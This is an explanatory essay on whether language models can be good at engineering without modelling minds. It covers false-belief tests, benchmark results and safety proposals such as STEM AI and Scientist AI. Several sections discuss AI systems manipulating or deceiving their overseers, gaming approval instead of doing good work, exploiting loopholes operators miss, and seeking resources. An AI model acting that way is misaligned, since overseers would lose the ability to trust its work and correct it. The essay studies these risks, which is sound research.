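# Can engineering competence be separated from theory of mind in trained models?

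## What would it mean to separate engineering competence from theory of mind?

A structural engineer can give an AI system the specification for a footbridge (the span, the weight of a full crowd, the grade of steel, the greatest permissible sag) and ask for a truss. The system has to find the force in every bar, choose bars thick enough not to yield or buckle, and check how far the frame bends under load. None of this depends on what anybody thinks. The client may then ask for the bridge to "feel safe". Calculation alone can't settle what that means, since a bridge can meet every limit in the building code and still bounce underfoot. The client might want a stiffer deck or a higher parapet, or might be remembering complaints about another bridge. The system has to work out what the client knows, fears and wants before it can turn the request into a limit on vibration and go back to calculating.

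The truss requires engineering competence, while the client's remark requires theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict behavior. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to handle both kinds of request from the same body of human writing. Some AI safety researchers hope a system could excel at engineering, mathematics and science without also learning to model minds, because a system that knows little about people would be less able to manipulate them. But "without" and "separate" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for the others.

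### What the terms cover

Engineering competence, defined narrowly for this question, is the ability to design, calculate, program and debug so that a thing works to a specification. The profession defines it more broadly. *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025), the standard that the American accreditation body ABET applies to engineering degrees, defines design as devising something "to meet desired needs and specifications within constraints", and its possible constraints include aesthetics, ergonomics and usability. ABET also expects graduates to communicate with a range of audiences and to work in teams. Much of this concerns people, so a definition that included all of it would make some theory of mind part of engineering competence and settle the question without investigation. The narrow definition therefore starts from a finished specification and leaves open who writes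 it.

In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978), Premack and Woodruff said that an individual has a theory of mind if he "imputes mental states to himself ...". They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because anyone who infers them can use them to predict behaviour.

Most tests measure only a narrow part of theory of mind, belief tracking, which means keeping what a person believes apart from what is true. For example, a fitter might drill bolt holes from revision B of a drawing, unaware that revision C has moved them. To predict where the fitter will drill, you have to keep track of the old positions as the fitter's belief and the new positions as the fact. The client with the footbridge, however, may have no false beliefs, and the designer has to infer what the client wants.

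A human model is broader than either, covering anything a system has learned about people, including their skill, style and habits. The term comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), in which Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant used it both for systems that learn what people value and for systems that imitate other aspects of human thought or behaviour. A human model need not track beliefs. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a small network only to predict the next character in written records of chess games, and found that it had learned to estimate how strong the players were. A beginner and a master continue the same position differently, so estimating strength improves the prediction. This estimate describes a trait of the player, not the player's beliefs. A weak player may well have overlooked a threatened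 bishop, but the estimate does not record what that player overlooked.

A human model is broader than theory of mind, so finding one inside an engineering system would not show that the system has theory of mind. A system that had lost all its belief tracking could also still contain a great deal of information about people.

### How a language model comes by its abilities

A language model starts as a network whose parameters, often billions of numbers, are set at random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network. At each point, the network gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave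 to the true next token. The objective has no separate term for engineering or for people's beliefs, so whatever the model learns about them in pretraining, it learns because that helped to predict text.

Post-training comes next. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes three common forms of it. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Training for reasoning teaches the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

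A finding about theory of mind may therefore hold at one stage of training but not at another. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) warn in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* that reports of success at theory of mind often concern models with additional training of this kind, and do not apply to models that have only learned to predict words. A developer can intervene either before pretraining, by choosing the text, or afterwards, by altering a network that has already learned from all of it.

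### Sally's marble

The usual test of belief tracking is the false-belief task, and its best-known version is a short scene with two dolls. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it from a puppet play that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne hides the marble in her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child who has been watching, "Where will Sally look for her marble?"

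The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still believes the marble is where she left it. The child also answers two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. A child who missed the move would also point to the basket, but would get the marble's real location wrong. A child who had forgotten the basket would get the original location wrong, so a wrong answer about Sally could not be attributed to a failure to understand her.

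To answer the control questions, a child needs only a situation model, which represents who and what is where in the scene, regardless of what anyone believes. The question about where Sally will search also requires representing her belief. It is informative only if that belief is false, a point that Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett among others. If the marble had stayed in the basket, anyone who knew where it was could have predicted Sally's search from its location alone.

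The story also relies on the unstated assumption that Sally wants her marble. Leslie (2000) points out that predicting where she will look depends on her desire as well as her belief. If she had come back for her coat, the basket would be the wrong answer.

Bloom and German had two objections to using the task as *the* test of theory of mind, and both apply to machines. The first is that passing takes more than theory of mind. The child has to follow a story with two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look. In a comparison task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the photograph shows. This makes similar demands on memory but involves an outdated picture instead of a belief. (Similarly, the question of where the fitter will drill is about a mind, unlike the question of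 where revision B puts the holes, which is only about a drawing.) Three-year-olds tend to fail both tasks, so their trouble with Sally may have little to do with understanding minds.

The other complaint is that theory of mind involves more than passing the false-belief task. Children too young to pass it already attribute goals to others and understand pretence. So an intervention that lowers a language model's score on stories like Sally's may only have damaged its memory for stories, and a model that fails them may still be good at inferring people's goals. How far to trust a language model's *correct* answers is a separate dispute.

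### Four senses of "separate"

Someone who says that engineering competence and theory of mind are separable may be making any of these claims:

- *Separation in scores*: across models in general, skill at engineering is a poor guide to skill at theory of mind.
- *Separation by location*: inside a single network, the two abilities depend on different neurons, layers or modules.
- *Separation by removal*: someone can take a trained model and delete its theory of mind while its engineering survives.
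- *Separation in learning*: a system can become a good engineer without theory of mind ever forming in it.

It is tempting to slide from one of these to the next, and none of the slides is valid.

Two abilities can be impaired separately even if a single system handles both. When one patient loses an ability and keeps another, and a second patient shows the reverse, neuropsychologists call the pattern a double dissociation. Many have taken it as a sign that the brain handles the two abilities in separate modules, and some argued in this way for separate stores of abstract and concrete words. But in *Commentary on Thomas*, James McClelland and Gary Lupyan describe neural-network models in which a single integrated system produces such patterns, citing Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) among other papers. Nor does separate location mean that scores will vary independently.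 Two abilities could occupy entirely different neurons and still improve together from model to model, because larger networks with more training data get better at both.

A model can also score badly on a test of an ability it has. Maia-2 is a chess network that imitates human players of a chosen rating, including their mistakes. In many positions it blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found that the network's internal states carried much the same information about the board at every setting. Retraining only the final layer, which turns those states into moves, raised its share of best moves in such positions from 14 to 83 per cent at the lowest ratings, so the weak play had not come from missing knowledge. A language model that does badly on questions about beliefs might likewise represent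 more about those beliefs than its answers show.

The opposite error is to read too much into a good score. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, separate two things people mean when they credit a model with theory of mind: that its answers match people's answers, or that it reaches them by the same computation. In their comparison with multiplication, a lookup table can return the right product every time without having learned the method people use. Scores are evidence about the answers, but claims about where an ability is located in the network are about the computation and need evidence from inside the network.

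Locating theory of mind in a network would not guarantee that it could be removed. Even if it had its own neurons, deleting them might damage engineering ability, because the circuits for engineering could depend on what those neurons compute. It might also leave theory of mind intact, because other parts of the network could hold a second copy. Researchers had assumed that the way to overwrite a fact in a language model was to edit the layers that a tracing method identified as storing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), by Peter Hase and colleagues, found that the tracing gave no insight into which layer was best to edit. The same could presumably happen with something as diffuse as an understanding of people. Even a successful removal would not prove that the two abilities had been separate, since further training can suppress an ability through small changes spread over the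 whole network.

How hard it is to separate the two abilities depends largely on whether anyone designed the boundary between them. Mahowald and colleagues distinguish architectural modularity, in which engineers assemble a system from distinct components, from emergent modularity, in which specialised parts form during training. In an assembled system, removing an ability might only require removing a component, provided that the other components had not learned the same ability in training. If the specialisation emerged during training, someone first has to find the boundary, which may not be clean.

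Separation in learning concerns how a system acquires its abilities. According to *Thoughts on Human Models*, an AI that trains in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop human models than one that trains on human text and video. If such a system became a superb designer of trusses without developing human models, that would prove that designing trusses does not require theory of mind. It would not help a developer who already has a model pretrained on human text, because that model learned about steel and people together and may use much of the same machinery for both.

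The inference also fails in the other direction. A model might keep its engineering competence after theory of mind is removed, even if it could not have acquired that competence without it. Masons similarly need a timber frame to build a stone arch, but can remove the frame once the last stone is in. For a model learning engineering from human writing, theory of mind could help during training, for example by letting the model discount a forum post whose author has plainly misunderstood the question, and be unnecessary afterwards.

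A single system without theory of mind, however it came about, would also not change the pattern of scores among ordinary models. If the motive is safety, it would not be enough to find models whose theory of mind is weaker than their engineering, or sits in different neurons, because those models still have a theory of mind.

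## Why would anyone want an AI that can engineer but does not model minds?

The usual reason is safety. Kumar and Garrabrant wrote *Thoughts on Human Models* for researchers who hoped to make artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) safe by having it learn what people value. They thought the field was neglecting the alternative of a powerful system that knows as little about people as possible. They gave four reasons for wanting such a system but also listed difficulties, and they did not consider the case decisive.

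### Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons

Suppose a city wants an AGI to design its mass transit system. The developers first test it on data from invented cities, and it returns designs that look sensible, with metrics and arguments to support them. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how much this should reassure the developers depends on whether the system models the people checking its work. The city wants a good transit system, but the developers can only measure whether they approve of the design. If the system has a model of transit but not of its judges, a design that looks good probably is good. A system that also models what its judges find convincing can use that to win their approval, and will tend to do so wherever a convincing design is easier to find than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits, and compare it to students preparing for a test by studying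 past tests instead of the material.

The problem doesn't disappear completely when a system has no model of its judges, because developers who reject every design with a visible flaw, adjust the system and try again are selecting for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker, because it acts once per round of debugging, while a system that models humans can optimise for approval throughout its search.

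Their next reason is that developers make mistakes. A faulty system that knows nothing of human preferences will probably fail in some way unrelated to them, whereas one that represents them in detail could fail by pursuing their opposite. This happened on a small scale in 2019, when OpenAI was using people's ratings to train its language model GPT-2. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and a second term, so the text stayed fluent. OpenAI had told the raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. If the reward had been for solving puzzles, the same bug would only have produced a system that was bad at puzzles.

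Kumar and Garrabrant discuss two other dangers under the heading of bugs. A good psychological model would help a misbehaving system predict which loopholes its operators will overlook and how they will react to its actions. And if a system cares about human values, an outsider can extort it by threatening those values.

The remaining two reasons are more speculative, since they assume that a model of a person may resemble one. If the model could feel pain, just running it could be a moral wrong, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime. People also pursue goals, so a system that predicts them well might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises this last risk only slightly.

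### The behaviorist genie and STEM AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described such a system on Arbital, an online reference site. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines it as an AI whose designers have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models permits. ("Genie" is Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and the behaviourists were psychologists, such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside the mind.) The system could presumably predict that people leave a building when the alarm sounds, without representing their belief that there is a fire. It would therefore keep some models of people but give up most of theory of mind. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that it might still understand the material world well enough to invent nanotechnology.

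The restriction also covers minds that aren't human. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the genie from modelling distant superintelligences, and he hoped it would find self-improvement harder if it had only a limited understanding of its own mind.

Enforcing the limit would be difficult. One design needs a reliable way to detect whenever the AI is modelling a human or anything people affect, which for a bridge might include the traffic. In another design, the developers know all of the AI's algorithms and approve each new subject before the AI may model it. This would take constant vigilance, especially if the AI tried to open a new subject involving people every second.

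*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a proposal to train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. During training, developers would use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to check that it wasn't modeling anything else. This is an attempt at separation in learning, since it aims to keep theory of mind from ever forming.

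Hubinger didn't expect the restricted training to make STEM AI safe by itself. The best possible solver of technical problems would probably still have goals that put it at odds with people, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any task. The hope was that developers could more easily stop such goals from forming in a system that didn't model humans. Even then, a system that considered only technical problems might build a second system that considered other things.

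These proposals share an argument with three premises:

- Manipulating people requires a model of them.
- A system that never learned such a model is further from manipulating people than one that did.
- Much of the valuable work that people want from advanced AI is technical.

If all of this is true, developers could have many of the benefits of advanced AI with less of the danger.

### Does manipulation require a model of the person?

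*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) treats advanced theory of mind as a safety risk in itself, with invasion of privacy among the dangers. A related assumption, which seems obvious, is that a swindler has to know what the victim believes and wants. However, an experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can persuade without planning around what their targets believe and want.

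A persuader had to convince a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Nine facts described how the proposals would affect things the target might care about, such as the speed of AI development, and the target didn't know four of them. Learning two particular facts would persuade the target, but learning all four would lead to a different choice, so the persuader had to disclose only some of them. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in one condition, and had to ask or infer it in the other.

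Moore and colleagues compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with human persuaders. In the first experiment, the target was a program that changed its choice only in response to relevant facts. o3 excelled when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but did no better than chance when it had to discover them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. In two later experiments, the targets were people, who played an assigned role in one and gave their own opinions in the other. o3 persuaded them better than human persuaders did. Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can succeed without explicit reasoning about minds, for example through rhetoric.

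The evidence for this is weaker than it first looks, because o3 outperformed people by a statistically significant margin when the researchers had given the persuaders information about the target. It also doesn't show that a system with no model of people could persuade anyone. o3 learned from a vast amount of human writing, and knowing which phrases tend to sway readers is a model of people even if it doesn't track their beliefs. The result is still evidence against the narrower hope that removing only an AI's theory of mind, and keeping the rest of what it knows about people, would stop it from manipulating them.

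The weakness in o3 is also not a fixed feature of language models. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan a series of actions that would give other agents particular beliefs, without persuading them through conversation. GPT-5 completed around 80 per cent of these tasks, more than the human participants did, though context affected its performance more than theirs.

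A system can also fool people without modeling them. When the transit developers keep adjusting the system until they see no flaws, they can end up with a design that deceives them even though nothing inside the system represents a developer. The premise that fooling people requires a model of them is plausible for deliberate manipulation of a particular person, but false if it's meant to cover every way a system's output can mislead.

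### Is a system that never learned about people further from manipulating them?

*Thoughts on Human Models* describes human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space". One commenter thought this sounded like magical thinking. A police analyst might fit a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will go unsolved, and nobody would worry that the model was close to a program for committing the perfect crime.

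Garrabrant later gave a more precise account of the closeness in a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind (Bensinger 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). Garrabrant's main concern was now that overseers couldn't tell a system that models people from one that manipulates them, rather than that the first might turn into the second. With twenty years of work, researchers might learn to tell from a network's internals whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but Garrabrant saw no hope of telling whether a system already thinking about its overseer means to help or to manipulate. Forbidding all thought about people would at least give overseers a boundary they might be able to check. The police analyst's model is not a counterexample to this version of the argument, because anyone can read its coefficients.

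Shah's main objection was that avoiding human models also rules out human oversight of the system's reasoning. Developers can train a system on results alone, such as whether a simulated bridge stands up, which may contain little information about people. If people also examine the system's reasoning and reward it when it is good, the rewards depend on what those overseers notice, understand and accept, so the system is likely to learn about them. Without such feedback, the system has to learn to reason on its own, and may end up reasoning in ways that nobody understands.

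Before the conversation, Shah hadn't appreciated how much information about people this feedback adds. He guessed at a tenfold increase for a system that does physics, though he admitted that he had made the number up. For a system that does marketing, he thought the feedback would hardly matter, because the task already involves so much information about people. Garrabrant agreed that running a large search for new ways of reasoning carries a risk of its own. He thought the two risks were too different to rank, and wanted work on both.

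Whether to keep a system ignorant of people depends on how well they will be able to oversee its reasoning. Giving up that oversight is a bad trade if overseers can reliably tell help from manipulation. If they can't, the oversight achieves little and teaches the system about them. Shah was much more optimistic than Garrabrant about such oversight. Garrabrant's plan also depends on inspection, but only to detect whether the system is thinking about people. Overseers could in principle check for that without training the system on what they find, which would reveal less about them than rewarding each step of its reasoning.

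An AI's ignorance of people may also be temporary. Shah thought the approach might be safer for a system somewhat more intelligent than people, but found it more frightening for a vastly more intelligent one. If such a system had goals, it would probably seek resources, and so have a reason to study the outside world. It would find people there and could learn about them quickly. Garrabrant didn't want to rely on the approach forever either.

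Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Arbital that the restriction doesn't make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine an AI that its developers could control only until it started thinking about people. Something would have to be deeply wrong with such an AI, and it would probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a strong objection to relying on ignorance of minds as the only safeguard, but a weaker one to using it alongside others. A commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's post gave a toy calculation for safeguards in general. Suppose that three safeguards each work in 60 per cent of accidents, and that one is enough to prevent disaster. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent, if their failures are independent, but only 60 per cent if they always fail together. A safeguard that doesn't depend on the system having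 learned human values correctly could therefore be valuable even if it is no more reliable than the rest, because it might still work when they fail.

Several commenters doubted that anyone could build such a system, and thought researchers should accept that human models will be present and work out how to deal with them. Kumar and Garrabrant concede part of this, noting that a request for a transit system contains information about passengers, and that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. One commenter added that reducing the total amount of human modelling might leave a system with human models that are fewer but implicit and harder to understand. For Garrabrant's purposes, that could be worse than having explicit ones.

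The best reply in the thread was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, not to remove every trace of humanity. A system could pick up a puzzle-setter's taste for symmetry without learning anything that would help it deceive the puzzle-setter. It would take experiments to find out whether filtering the training data could keep out the more dangerous knowledge.

### How much would technical ability achieve alone?

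Hubinger suggests that solving purely technical problems, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, might cure major illnesses and might be worth more than anything else advanced AI could offer. If those are the benefits people want, a system confined to technical problems could be good enough.

Many commenters on Kumar and Garrabrant's post worried less about a shortage of technical problems than about telling the system which solutions people want. One argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the set of behaviours the system might adopt, so the most useful systems will be those that acquire the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system with a good idea of what you want already understands you quite well, so on this view a system that can't model people can't serve them properly. *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) likewise treats theory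 of mind as an opportunity as well as a risk, since it may affect how well a model works out a user's goals and adapts to them in conversation.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this difficulty. Explicit specifications are fragile because they usually leave out something people care about. Nobody knows how to automate the step from a vague request to a correct specification without modelling humans, so people would have to do much of that work themselves. In the footbridge example, an engineer would find out what the client means by "feel safe", write down a limit on vibration, and give the AI only that limit. How much of engineering can be divided this way is a separate, large question. Kumar and Garrabrant also allow that some human ways of thinking may be worth copying to improve performance, and that copying them may bring in information about human preferences.

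An AI that does not model minds might be useful and still lose to a more useful system. Christiano said it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a large loss of effectiveness for safety. He thought it would require a group or world to be very well coordinated and every reasonable alternative to have failed. A developer that gives up human models gains little protection if a competitor keeps them and builds a more capable system.

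Hubinger notes that STEM AI is the only one of his eleven proposals that could not help with alignment research, because its safety depends on not thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. STEM AI could therefore make powerful AI easier to build without making it any safer. Hubinger suggests that it might help indirectly by working on technologies such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), but he is unsure whether this would be possible or useful. Garrabrant offered Shah a similar idea, more as a proof that such a path might exist than as a plan.

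By the end of their conversation, Garrabrant and Shah agreed that the approach would probably fail. Shah thought human oversight was more promising and wanted most of the effort to go there. Garrabrant had no plan he thought likely to work, so he considered a neglected one worth trying. Shah still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Any developer can do this without first solving the problem of human models.

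### Removing the motive instead of the knowledge

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, has proposed Scientist AI, which sounds similar to STEM AI but rests on a different idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the proposal. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to keep the intelligence, restrict the means, and prevent the goals from forming.

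In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that the system would train on the same data as current frontier models, including text that people write, and not only on scientific data. But a step called contextualization would first turn most statements into records of who said what. For example, instead of learning from the bare sentence "this weld will hold", the system might learn that a contributor to a welding forum wrote it in 2014. The system would treat whether the weld will hold as an unknown that it has to infer from all the evidence.

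Scientist AI would probably need more knowledge of people, not less, because to judge a claim it has to consider whether the source was well informed, mistaken or trying to sell something. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine somebody flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model might start repeating them, while Scientist AI would only get better at understanding the people who make them.

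*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version. The predictor estimates P(*y* | *x*, *D*), the probability that a statement *y* is true given a context *x* and the contextualized data *D*. Training rewards it for approximating this probability and never for what happens after somebody acts on its answer, a property the paper calls consequence invariance. Such a predictor can model other agents' plans and deceptions without having plans of its own.

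Bengio and colleagues also prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm despite a guardrail that blocks risky answers, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be rare among randomly initialised networks, and nothing in the training would directly favour them. The proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that contain the predictor. Bengio and colleagues also specify what contextualization must achieve but do not give a finished algorithm for it. Critics whose objections came up in Rob Wiblin's April 2026 interview with Bengio doubted that the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and thought it might arrive too late to matter.

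Suppose an unsound bridge can't open until a safety inspector approves it. Scientist AI might predict which misleading sentence would persuade the inspector to sign, but its training would have given it no reason to use that sentence. STEM AI might have a reason to get the bridge approved, if it had acquired the wrong goals, but without theory of mind it would not know what inspectors find persuasive.

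Scientist AI and STEM AI therefore leave different dangers. Scientist AI has no motive to deceive the inspector, but a person who does could use it for that purpose. For this reason, Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access to the system, and they suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents behave. STEM AI would be little use to a swindler, but it could help someone design a weapon, and if it had goals of its own, it might pursue them by technical means that don't involve deception. A successful Scientist AI would not be evidence that engineering competence can exist without theory of mind, because it would have both.

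## Do language models answer correctly when the answer depends on what someone believes?

The best models of 2026 almost always answer correctly on simple stories. They are much less reliable when a question involves several people's beliefs about each other's beliefs, and a small change to a familiar story can still lead them to a wrong answer. Researchers have argued since 2023 about what the correct answers show, and that debate matters more than the scores for whether engineering competence can be separated from theory of mind.

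### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind had emerged in large language models as a by-product of training. In one of his test stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what Sam would see on opening the bag, it gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 per cent. When it completed a sentence about what she believed was in the bag, it gave "chocolate" 99 per cent. Other stories resembled Sally's. In one, John puts a cat in a basket, and Mark moves it to a box while John is out.

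For the version Kosinski published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that no model could have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either language models now had theory of mind, or the standard tests had never measured it.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed these stories in ways that should have changed the answers. When the bag was made of transparent plastic, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 per cent probability that she believed the bag held chocolate. That probability was 98 per cent when the story said that Sam couldn't read, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the other story, Mark had moved the cat to the box himself, but GPT-3.5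 predicted that he would think it was in the basket.

Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a good average, just as nobody would say a machine had learned to multiply if it got a hundred easy products right and then failed completely on 213 × 261. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2024), Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested models on a wider set of tasks and reached a similar conclusion. The models again failed on altered examples, which suggested that their successes came from shallow heuristics. In one example, a computer engineer finds a hard drive with a misleading label, and her boss tells her what is really on it.

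Two later findings complicate this conclusion. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-bag story step by step to find the source of the models' errors. Often the models had failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Stating this in the story removed many of the errors, so the models had lacked knowledge about transparent containers more than knowledge about minds. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found GPT-4 at or above the human level on ordinary false-belief stories. People also did worse when the stories had Ullman-style changes, though not nearly as badly as the models.

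### Forty-one open models and 192 stories

Much of this early work tested a few commercial models whose size and training data were secret. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 41 open-weight models from five families. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model.

In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out. Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "David thinks the wine is in the". Twelve scenarios, each in sixteen versions, made 192 passages. The versions differed in whether David was there when the wine moved, whether the last sentence said what he "thinks" or where he "looks", which place the story mentioned first, and which it mentioned last. Varying the order of the places keeps a model from doing well by always naming the one mentioned last.

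Trott and colleagues didn't ask the models for an answer. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two places:

log odds = log *P*(garage) − log *P*(fridge)

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the garage (the old location) and 0.2 to the fridge (the new one), the log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. Positive log odds favour the old location, which is the right answer if David was away. They should be negative if he saw the move. A model counted as sensitive to what David knew if its log odds reliably shifted with his presence or absence.

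Only 14 of the 41 models passed this test, all of them with a shift in the right direction. A model can pass this test and still often be wrong, because the shift may be too small to change which place it favours. The best models favoured the right place 74.5 per cent of the time, and the average was 56.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. In an earlier experiment, 613 people each completed one passage, and 82.7 per cent of them were right.

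Size was the only property that clearly predicted accuracy, which rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The amount of training text made no significant difference across the 41 models, although *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy over the course of pretraining depends on both size and the amount of training text. Larger models were not always more accurate. The best model had 13 billion parameters and beat one with 32 billion. When Trott and colleagues ran seven larger models, of up to 72 billion parameters, all seven were sensitive but none scored above 73.4 per cent.

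*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap using different stories. The 54 open-weight models it tested averaged 77.2 per cent on false-belief questions, while people averaged 98.3 per cent. All but three of the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. Neither study tested the strongest commercial models, so neither shows the best that language models can do.

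### The word "thinks"

Trott and colleagues also found that the models favoured the old location more when the sentence was about where David "thinks" the wine is than when it was about where he "looks" for it, though logically both should have the same answer. People showed the same bias, and its size was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range.

A likely reason is that speakers tend to choose "thinks" when they doubt what follows. "David thinks the wine is in the garage" suggests that it isn't. If everyone agreed that it was there, the speaker would more naturally say that David *knows* it. A model can learn this association from the contexts in which "thinks" appears, without working out what David saw. David's presence or absence had a far larger effect on people than on any of the 41 models, so the statistics of language seem to explain the bias better than they explain people's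 grasp of what David knows.

The bias makes some tests too easy. If every story in a test contains a false belief, a model that always favours the outdated answer after "thinks" will get full marks. Only stories in which the character saw the move can reveal the bias. It may also have contributed to the failures Ullman found. In all eight altered stories, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer a higher probability after "thinks" or "believes" than after a sentence that avoided those words. In the transparent bag story, for example, it wrongly completed the sentence about what Sam believed, but correctly favoured popcorn when the sentence said that she was delighted and loved eating what she had found.

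### Frontier models in 2026

The leading models now answer questions about stories like Sally's correctly. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, which all write out reasoning before they answer. The models made no mistakes on simple false-belief stories, and only Grok-3-mini made mistakes on stories about what one character believes another believes. GPT-5 also explained every lie, white lie, sarcastic remark and double bluff in a set of harder stories.

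Because Ullman's stories had been public for years, de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones with the same changes. The models now passed most of them, including the transparent container with a false label. They still did badly when someone moved an object between two transparent containers, or from the top of one container to the top of another, where anybody coming back into the room would see it. GPT-5 got half marks on the first kind, Claude, R1 and Grok scored zero on it, and all four scored zero on the second. There were only two stories of each kind, so these scores are rough. De Haan and colleagues think training models to reason has made them more consistent at finding the right answer, but doubt that it has given them a new way of understanding minds.

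Harder tests use questions about beliefs about beliefs. For example, "Where does the architect think the engineer thinks the foreman thinks the fitter thinks the bolt holes go?" is a fourth-order question because it has four layers of belief. But if all four people received revision C of the drawing at the same meeting, the answer is the location shown in revision C, and a model can give it without tracking each layer separately.

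*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a question's nesting is needed to answer it. For each layer of the question, the method finds the latest event in the story that settles the answer up to that layer. The number of different events is the question's effective order. If the architect got revision C on Tuesday, but last saw the engineer receive a drawing on Monday, when it was revision B, then what the architect believes and what the architect thinks the engineer believes depend on different events. Asking which revision the architect thinks the engineer believes is current therefore has an effective order of two.

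By this measure, older tests were much easier than they looked. In Hi-ToM, a widely used test, only 2.5 per cent of the fourth-order questions had an effective order of four, and 85 per cent had a right answer that was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location. Researchers had used another test to report that language models reached adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind, with GPT-4 ahead of people at the sixth order. You et al. found no question in that test with an effective order above three.

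They then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event, and gave them to four models in September 2026. The models had to answer without extended reasoning. Twenty people also answered some of the questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92 | 62 | 59 | 33 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70 | 33 | 43 | 16 | 22 |
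| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 35 | 41 | 17 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60 | 49 | 33 | 15 | 14 |
| People | 58 | 32 | 58 | 7 | 12 |

People were scored on only three stories, which they couldn't reread while answering, so we can't conclude that the models are better than people at this. But people's low scores show that a model can fail such questions without being less capable than an ordinary adult.

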